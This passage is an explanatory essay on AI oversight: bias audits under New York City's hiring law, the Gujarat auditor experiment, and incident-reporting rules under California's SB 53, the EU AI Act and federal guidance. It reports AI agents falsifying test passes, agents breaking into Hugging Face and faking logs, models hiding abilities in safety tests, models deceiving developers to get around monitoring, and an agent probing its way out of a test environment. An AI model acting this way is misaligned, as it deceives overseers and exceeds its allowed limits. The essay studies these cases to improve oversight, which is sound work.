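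In an audit of outcomes, the auditor uses the bank's past decisions to compare, for example, how often it refused men and women with similar incomes. The regulator has to decide which comparison matters and make sure the bank hands over all its decisions rather than a flattering selection. Some of the data may not exist, since many companies don't record applicants' race.

In an audit of the system, the auditor runs the model, changing one detail of an application at a time to see whether the score moves. This is the best way to find out what drives the refusals. It also demands the most of the regulator, which needs access to the model and staff who can test it, or who can at least tell whether a private auditor tested it properly.

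Even an audit of outcomes could uncover the falsified software tests from the earlier example. Suppose the 1,000 false passes are 1% of all the passes the agent recorded. An auditor who picks 300 recorded passes at random and reruns those tests has a 95% chance of finding at least one false pass. But this works only if the company has kept the old versions of its code and somebody thinks to check the passes.

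### New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or a promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

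This is an audit of outcomes, and its central figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group with the highest rate

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a hiring tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Under a US rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring process disadvantages a group. The ratio in this example is exactly at that threshold, and it would fall to 0.78 if the tool advanced one fewer woman.

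Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio. An employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

Some tools score each applicant, and the employer decides who advances. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide a large bias. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and they are 15 men and 5 women, women have a third of the men's chance of an interview. According to Gerchick and colleagues, one of the main faults of the audits they read is that the metrics don't match how employers use the tools.

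Missing data is another. Applicants often don't state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 applicants didn't state their sex:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who stated their sex | 200 of 400 selected | 180 of 400 selected | 0.90 |
| Applicants who didn't | 70 of 100 selected | 20 of 100 selected | not calculated |
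| Everyone | 270 of 500 selected | 200 of 500 selected | 0.74 |

The employer would publish an impact ratio of 0.90 and look fair. The gap among the missing applicants is extreme in this example, but when Gerchick and colleagues accounted for missing data, they found that many of the audited tools could be breaching the four-fifths rule. The city's rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unstable. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, employers omitted 20% of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

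Local Law 144 doesn't cover age or disability. In 2023 the federal employment regulator settled its first case about algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit of that software could have met all of the law's requirements and still missed the problem.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent these tools from a software vendor, so neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the vendor's code or training data. Employers may also pool their data with that of other companies using the same tool, in which case the posted ratio may be a poor measure of how any one company's applicants fared.

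### What a missing audit means

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, for up to 30 minutes each. *Null Compliance* reports that only 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than warehouse or shop jobs.

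According to the study, nobody can know how many of the employers without a posted audit, about 95% of those studied, broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them be subject to the law, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer without a posted audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for the public's inability to tell which of these is true.

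They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said that it used these tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York, which is some evidence that the law changed what an employer did. Another employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law didn't cover its tool.

An employer that withholds a bad audit looks the same as one that never needed an audit, and some employers appear to take advantage of this. Dye described the same problem for investors, who can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail that rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered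 and then declined to post the audit. The researchers also learned that one employer had taken down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't answer when they asked why.

An employer with a bad audit result may save money by not publishing it. The maximum penalty for one violation that lasts all year is $547,500, so an employer that sees a 2% chance of getting caught would expect to pay about $11,000. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. The city requires employers to publish evidence that another regulator might use against them, and no federal agency has promised leniency to those that comply.

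Published audits are hard to find. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, although more than 98% of those companies reportedly use software to track applicants. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so nobody could compare the two. The city keeps no public collection of audits. If employers had to file each audit with the city, and those claiming an exemption had to file a short explanation, the regulator would know which employers had posted nothing and why.

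### How the city enforced it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, waited mainly for complaints. In January 2024 it said it had received none, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). The New York State Comptroller later audited the department and counted two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025 (Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026)).

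Part of the reason for so few complaints was the city's 311 hotline. The Comptroller's staff posed as members of the public and called it about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. But even if three-quarters of real complaints were lost the same way, the two that the department received would imply only about eight in total. A more important reason is probably that rejected applicants, like refused borrowers, rarely know that a tool scored them.

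The department carried out one review of its own, covering 32 companies that had posted audits, and found a single problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had a workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it used neither. It had taken the 32 names from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it checked only companies that had made some effort to comply.

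Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources for the job. In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is weak reassurance, because the department had received two complaints and had overlooked most of the possible violations in the files it opened.

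The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It would not study why so few people complain, set up a way of finding violations without complaints, or commit to investigating all of the possible violations the Comptroller had found. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on these audits, report that the department has this power and rarely used it.

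The city has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, reports that the department has more money, more staff and a research and analytics division under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. A bill introduced in May 2026 would add an AI oversight office with its own complaint portal. If the office only waits for complaints, it will have the same trouble as its predecessor.

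Connecticut's law borrows from the New York law but doesn't require audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that from October 2027, employers in Connecticut must tell applicants what a hiring tool does, what data it uses and where the data came from. A notice helps applicants suspect that software was behind a rejection, which most can't do now, but it doesn't show whether the software treats groups differently. Connecticut allows courts to consider an employer's own bias tests when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to run them.

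### The Gujarat experiment

Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the result. But the employer still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire them the next year. The best evidence on how this arrangement affects audits comes from factories in western India.

The environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on this system with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose which plants would move to a new system. 3ie, a body that evaluates development programmes, puts the number that moved at 233.

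The other 240 carried on as before, choosing and paying their own auditors. In the new system, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- They had an independent technical agency return to a random sample of plants and repeat the auditors' measurements.
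- In the second year, they paid the auditors a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in factory smoke, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. A regulator that relied on those reports would have thought only a few plants were breaking the limit.

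Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant's reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Duflo and colleagues also found that the plants then cut their emissions, presumably because honest reports exposed them to penalties that the old reports had helped them avoid. This is the most encouraging result, since better information is of little use if nobody behaves differently. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements all began at the same time.

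Repeat measurements could deter false reports even where companies still choose their auditors, as an invented example shows. Suppose an auditor has 20 clients that each pay $50,000 a year, and it would lose one of them by filing a damning report. If nobody checks its work, a false report saves the auditor $50,000. But suppose someone repeats one audit in ten, and an auditor caught in a false report loses its licence and $1 million a year in fees. The expected cost of a false report is then $100,000, which is more than it saves. If auditors are assigned at random, an auditor has nothing to gain from pleasing the company it audits.

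### From factories to AI developers

Gujarat's method of paying auditors would transfer easily to AI. A regulator could charge developers a fee, put the money in a pool and choose the auditor itself. Assigning auditors at random would be harder. Gujarat had enough qualified auditors to draw from, but few organisations can examine a frontier model, and some of those have worked for the developer or hope to.

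The value of repeating an audit depends on what the auditor measured. A factory's emissions are a physical quantity with a legal limit, and a second team can measure them again with its own instrument. A bias audit is nearly as easy to repeat, because the second auditor needs only the applicant records and some arithmetic. But if the employer gave the first auditor a flattering set of records, a second auditor who uses the same set will reach the same wrong answer. The Comptroller's review in New York was in effect a second check of the regulator's work.

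An audit of a frontier developer would be much harder to repeat. No law sets a limit on how often an agent may falsify a test before its developer has to act, so two honest auditors could examine the same logs and disagree, and it makes sense to pay auditors a bonus for accuracy only when someone knows the correct answer. The Gujarat auditors could also inspect the chimney themselves, whereas an AI auditor usually sees what the developer decides to show. When OpenAI let METR investigate its agents after the Hugging Face break-in, METR had to agree not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

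The experiment is strong evidence that auditors bias their reports in favour of the client who pays them, and there is no obvious reason why AI auditors would behave differently. It is weaker evidence that the same remedy would work as well for frontier models. A regulator that copied only the central pool would remove one motive for lenient reports but could not tell whether the reports had improved.

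### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act. These include assessing and reducing systemic risks that its ranking algorithms might cause, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. The company has to give the auditor access to the relevant data and premises, so the auditor can examine more than documents.

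The auditor then gives an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The platform must later publish the report, though it may remove confidential information.

The European Commission names the platforms that the rules cover, which avoids the worst fault of the New York law. A platform can't quietly decide that it is exempt, and anyone can see that a missing report is a breach. However, the platform chooses and pays its auditor, as in the old system in Gujarat. To limit the conflict of interest, the Act bars auditors from having done certain other work for the platform in the previous year, auditing it for more than ten years in a row, or accepting a fee that depends on the result. Those rules should prevent the most blatant conflicts,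 but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to report favorably.

The criteria are also vague. A bias auditor in New York can at least divide one selection rate by another, but an auditor asked whether a video platform has done enough to protect children has no such number to calculate. That auditor may end up checking whether the platform followed its own procedure, and so review documents despite having the right to see much more.

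### Frontier developers

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required leading developers of frontier AI to undergo a third-party audit of their safety practices every year. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has no such requirement. No outsider has to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so the state will probably learn of a violation only from an employee.

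The 2026 break-in revived the argument over mandatory audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that under the earlier bill the state could have started to set up such audits and require companies to take measures against incidents like this one. The audits might have missed it, though. The agents exploited a flaw in an internal test over a few weeks, and an annual review of safety practices could easily have come at the wrong time or looked at a different test. A better argument for the audits is that they would have given an outsider a standing right to ask questions. After the break-in, outside investigators had access because OpenAI chose to grant it, and on OpenAI's terms.

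The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate those models themselves, but it doesn't require a yearly audit of any general-purpose model. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, but it needs a reason before doing so.

### Who should do the auditing

SB 1047 would have required developers to hire private auditors. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, argue that governments should do the most dangerous part of the auditing themselves. They compared nine auditing systems, including the EU's audits of online platforms. Most of the systems were American, and they covered fields such as aviation, finance, telecommunications and medical software. For each system, they asked who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

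Public bodies tended to do more where an error could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, where checking a company's claims was expensive, and where the information was sensitive. In aviation, they play a large part in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body supervises the auditors.

Frontier models resemble aircraft in most of these respects. Stein and colleagues therefore propose that public bodies take part directly in the safety-critical tests of a model, especially white-box tests, in which the examiner can see the model's internal workings. Private firms under public supervision would audit the developer's management and security and run black-box tests, in which they see only the model's inputs and outputs.

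The case for private auditors is mostly practical. They can hire faster, pay more and move between clients as demand changes, and for routine work a government team may cost more without finding more problems. But, as Stein and colleagues note, private auditors do poor work when they share a conflict of interest with the company, and the audits in Gujarat show how poor that work can be. The comparison by Stein and colleagues describes how governments divide the work but doesn't measure audit quality, so it doesn't settle which arrangement catches more problems.

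New York's experience shows weaknesses in both private and public oversight. The private auditors answered to the employers who hired them. The public department that overlooked most of the possible violations had no commercial reason to be lenient, but it lacked money and expertise and didn't use the help it had.

Most governments have far too few people to examine frontier models themselves. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a public body in the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees for auditing, as in nuclear safety. A regulator as small as the AI Office could still appoint private auditors, pay them from a levy on developers and have its own specialists repeat a few of the audits each year, which is close to what worked in Gujarat.

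## Incident reports that companies must file

A yearly audit can miss problems that arise after the auditor leaves, so some laws also require incident reports. California and the EU already require them from frontier developers, and New York and Illinois will from 2027.

The US federal government has no equivalent. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that other federal and state laws cover some cases. Companies listed on the stock market must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data. But a developer may have no clear duty to disclose that its model behaved alarmingly in a test if the model didn't hurt anyone outside the company.

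### What the laws require

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
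| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, with the same definition | 72 hours | State agencies | Annual report in New York |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing routinely |
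| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | At most 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities | Nothing routinely |

A report under SB 53 can be very short. It must include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The emergency services office may pass reports to the Governor, the Legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. The public will see only summaries that give totals without the companies' names. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

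Cal OES also expects large developers to send it a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The state could learn from these summaries about models that the public can't use yet, but they describe the developer's view of the risk and don't have to list what went wrong.

The EU asks for much more detail. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the European Commission's template for developers of the most advanced models. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the model, the chain of events, the evidence that the model was involved, and the developer's response. The developer updates this report every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then files a final report within 60 days. The full account includes the root cause, the inputs that led to the model's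 behaviour, and any safeguards that failed. The Commission says filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The deadlines for the first report come from the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
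- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The EU's penalties are also far larger than California's. Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

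Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that score loan applicants or sort job applications. The duty to report has little practical effect yet, because in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for most of these systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Once the duty applies, a firm whose loan-scoring model illegally discriminated against women would have to report the discrimination. But the deadline starts only when the firm knows about the incident and has at least a reasonable suspicion that its system caused it (Taylor Wessing, 2025). If the bank using the model never passes on its customers' complaints, the firm may never learn enough for the deadline to start.

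A short reporting deadline doesn't help if the company is slow to notice an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. Even a 72-hour deadline would have started more than two months after the event.

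### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

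*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, and that every type of incident it lists except deception requires actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would have no duty to report it under these laws until someone was hurt. New York and Illinois will therefore learn of the same few incidents as California, but sooner.

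Subtle misbehaviour usually causes no harm that a developer could trace, so only the deception clause could cover most of it. A developer must report a case only if the answer in every column below is yes.

| Case | Does the model deceive its developer? | Does it get around controls or monitoring? | Is this outside a test for such behaviour? | Does it show materially higher catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
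| An agent falsifies a customer's software tests | No, it deceives the customer | Not the developer's | Yes | Rarely |
| An agent falsifies its developer's software tests | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Rarely |
| A model hides a dangerous ability in a safety test | Yes | Probably | Depends on the test | Perhaps |
| A model lies in a test of whether it will lie | Yes | Perhaps | No | Perhaps |

The falsified tests from the earlier example fall outside the law because the agent was working for a customer. Even if the agent had been working for its own developer, the developer could argue that a false pass in an ordinary program has nothing to do with catastrophe. The same behavior across thousands of programs might be a worrying sign about the model, but the law doesn't require developers to add such cases together.

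The model that hides a dangerous ability is the most likely to qualify. The exclusion for evaluations probably wouldn't apply if the safety test was designed to measure the model's knowledge of biology rather than its honesty. But the developer would first have to work out that the model had failed on purpose, and the developer could easily accept the low score as accurate.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers deliberately try to provoke deception in tests, and they might otherwise have to report every successful attempt. But developers are also most likely to discover a deceptive model during tests designed to catch one. The first solid evidence that a new model deceives its monitors could come from such a test, and the developer could lawfully keep it to itself.

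The EU's definition covers incidents with or without deception. DLA Piper (2025) quote it as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. They add that many of its terms are vague or undefined. The word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly wide, but a falsified test would still count only if it led to one of these harms, for example if the untested program later failed in a hospital and hurt a patient.

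### The dispute over the Hugging Face hack

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could have applied. Jonathan Snow of the emergency services office told legislators on 10 August that the hack fell below the threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either.

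Arnold and Llerena had reached a more cautious conclusion in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions and trying to pass a test with stolen answers. On another reading, the agents used every available means to finish their task, and nothing public then showed that they had tried to hide what they did. The exclusion for evaluations arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents' skills could make a future disaster worse, but so could most improvements in AI models.

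After Snow testified, outside investigators reported the faked activity logs, which strengthened the evidence of deception. The new evidence didn't settle whether the hack showed a higher catastrophic risk, so the state could still have defended its answer. But it shows that when a definition depends on a model's methods, a developer may have to finish its investigation before it can tell whether it had a duty to report.

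Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the law should have covered the hack. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a model that acted autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It did not require the model to have deceived anyone, but OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased.

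Lawyers disagree about EU law too. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The case for a report rests largely on the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed and which lists cyberattacks among the events that developers must report. Under a legal note in the act, the act's duties cover a model's whole life, including before release.

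The first argument against having to report the attack is that the Act generally exempts testing before release. The Act also ranks above the code, and the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks, so the attack would have to qualify through its consequences. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. That might be a breach of fundamental rights if the datasets contained personal data, but it isn't obviously serious harm to property.

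The exemption for testing may matter more in future cases. Only one of the two models in the Hugging Face hack was unreleased. If an incident involved only unreleased models, the developer would have a stronger argument that the Act didn't apply yet. In July the AI Office also couldn't yet fine a developer that didn't report an incident. OpenAI told the Office about the hack anyway, so nobody had to settle whether it was obliged to.

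### The federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a wider definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document recommends ten voluntary practices to companies that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

Under the guidance, a control incident happens when an agent's "significant uninstructed actions" break or get around the limits its operator has set. Those limits may define the agent's task or protect human oversight, and they can be implicit. The definition applies whether or not the agent deceived anyone, anyone outside the company was affected, or the agent was in a test. The Hugging Face hack clearly qualifies. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the guidance treats the agent's actions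 as instructed, so a company would handle that as an ordinary cyberattack.

A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might find a password that would let it leave its test environment, try it, and fail only because an engineer had changed the password that morning. The company would then know that its agent will try to leave.

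Falsified software tests could also count as control incidents, because an agent that records a false pass does something nobody told it to do and makes it harder for engineers to check its work. A company might argue that one false pass isn't "significant". The guidance tells companies to set their own criteria and severity scores in advance, so two developers could classify the same conduct differently.

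The guidance also covers company practices that Hoefer summarises as preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agents did, finding the root cause and keeping tamper-resistant logs. The usual way to protect a log is to send each entry to a separate computer where the agent can add entries but can't change or delete them. Each entry can also carry a code calculated from the previous entry, so that the codes no longer match if an entry is later changed.

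Such a log would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to fake their records, but it wouldn't stop an agent from writing a false entry, such as a claim that a test passed when it didn't. The log therefore has to record the commands the agent ran and what the computer returned, not only the agent's own statements.

Nobody can be fined for ignoring these practices. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and an official at the Department of War is designing a disclosure process, but Hoefer mentions no law behind the demand. California could give the guidance some legal force through SB 53, which lets the emergency services office designate a federal guidance document if its reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer could then choose to follow that document instead of the state's standards,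 and would violate SB 53 if it failed to do so. However, a developer would have little reason to choose the wider federal definition unless it wanted one procedure for both governments.

### How other industries do it

Incident reporting is newer in AI than in many other industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine American industries with established systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It compares systems along seven dimensions. These dimensions also show how much SB 53 differs from the systems for aircraft and automated vehicles.

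| Dimension | SB 53 | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Federal crash reports for automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Mainly accountability | Learning | Both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers and the public, to the state | Pilots, controllers and other staff, to NASA | Manufacturers and operators, to the road safety agency |
| Type of incident | Safety and security | Safety | Safety |
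| How far the risk has gone | Mostly actual harm | Mostly near misses and hazards | Crashes |
| Enforcement | Compulsory for developers | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Anonymity | Confidential | Confidential, and NASA removes names | Companies named |
| What happens next | Annual summary; other agencies may get the report | Safety alerts and a public database | Published data, investigations and recalls |

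Wei and Heim found that incident reporting systems rarely achieve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. Pilots are more likely to admit mistakes if they won't be punished for them, but a regulator that has promised not to use those reports can't hold an airline to account with them. Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems for separate goals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

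Several sources are also better than one, because different people know about different incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7%. The 91% rate is remarkably high, but a bird strike is about the easiest incident to report, because the crew usually notices, there may be a dent or a dead bird, and nobody gets blamed.

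Private databases such as the AI Incident Database collect news stories and reports from volunteers. Wei and Heim consider them a good first step, but the databases often lack the technical details needed to prevent a repeat.

### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

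The FAA started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, took over collecting the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or pilots with a recent violation on their record. NASA's analysts can phone the pilot with questions before they remove the names and add the report to a public database.

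*AI incident reporting*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the reporting system with drastically reducing the death rate in US aviation. The system probably helped, but airlines were also installing alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, so it can't account for the whole decline. Its reports also can't show how common a mistake is, because nobody knows how many pilots make it without reporting it.

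An AI developer could run a similar reporting system for its engineers, or a neutral body could run one for the whole industry. The comparison with pilots is weaker when an AI agent makes the mistake. A pilot remembers a mistake and has a reason to report it, but an engineer has to discover what an agent did before reporting it.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and advanced driver-assistance systems. They must report a serious crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whether or not the system caused the crash. Companies originally had one day to report the worst crashes and ten days to send an update. In 2025 NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days.

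Under the 30-second rule, a carmaker can't avoid reporting a crash by deciding that the human driver was to blame, so NHTSA doesn't have to argue with it about causes. Under SB 53's deception clause, by contrast, a developer has to judge the model's methods and the size of a hypothetical risk before it knows whether to report.

The reports still don't give a fair comparison between companies. In NHTSA's first release of data, covering about ten months, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla had many cars with such a system on the road, and the cars sent it crash data automatically. Other manufacturers often didn't learn of a crash until a customer complained. NHTSA warned that it had no figures for the miles each system had driven, and that companies with better data might report more crashes. Similarly, a developer that reads all its agents' logs could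 look worse than its competitors because it finds more incidents to report.

The order was little help when Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, reported a crash but left out the most important fact, that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

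Cruise met officials the next day and played them a video, but nobody from the company mentioned the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it in the video. Cruise's initial written reports to NHTSA also left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings.

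In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Losing its permits harmed the company far more than these penalties did.

Cruise met its first deadline but still misled the regulator. The truth came out within weeks because the crash happened on a public street, with a badly injured victim, emergency workers and several agencies asking questions. If a regulator received an equally incomplete report about an AI agent in an internal test, it would probably have nothing to compare the report with. The EU's template guards against incomplete reports better than California's short statement does, because developers must set out the chain of events and the evidence, and can't leave out an important step without risking a false statement.

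### How much goes unreported in medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of what reporting systems miss, because researchers can compare the reports with patients' records. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found a median estimate that 94% went unreported. At that rate, 60 reports would mean 1,000 cases. But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so 60 reports could easily mean anything from about 330 cases to 3,000.

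Hospitals' internal incident systems do little better. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that they had captured about 14% of the events that harmed a sample of Medicare patients. Staff hadn't considered about 62% of the events reportable, and another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time.

These figures suggest that fear of punishment is only part of the problem. A safe harbour does not help a nurse who thinks an infection is a normal complication, or an engineer who thinks a false pass is an ordinary bug. Specific examples of what to report would probably help them more.

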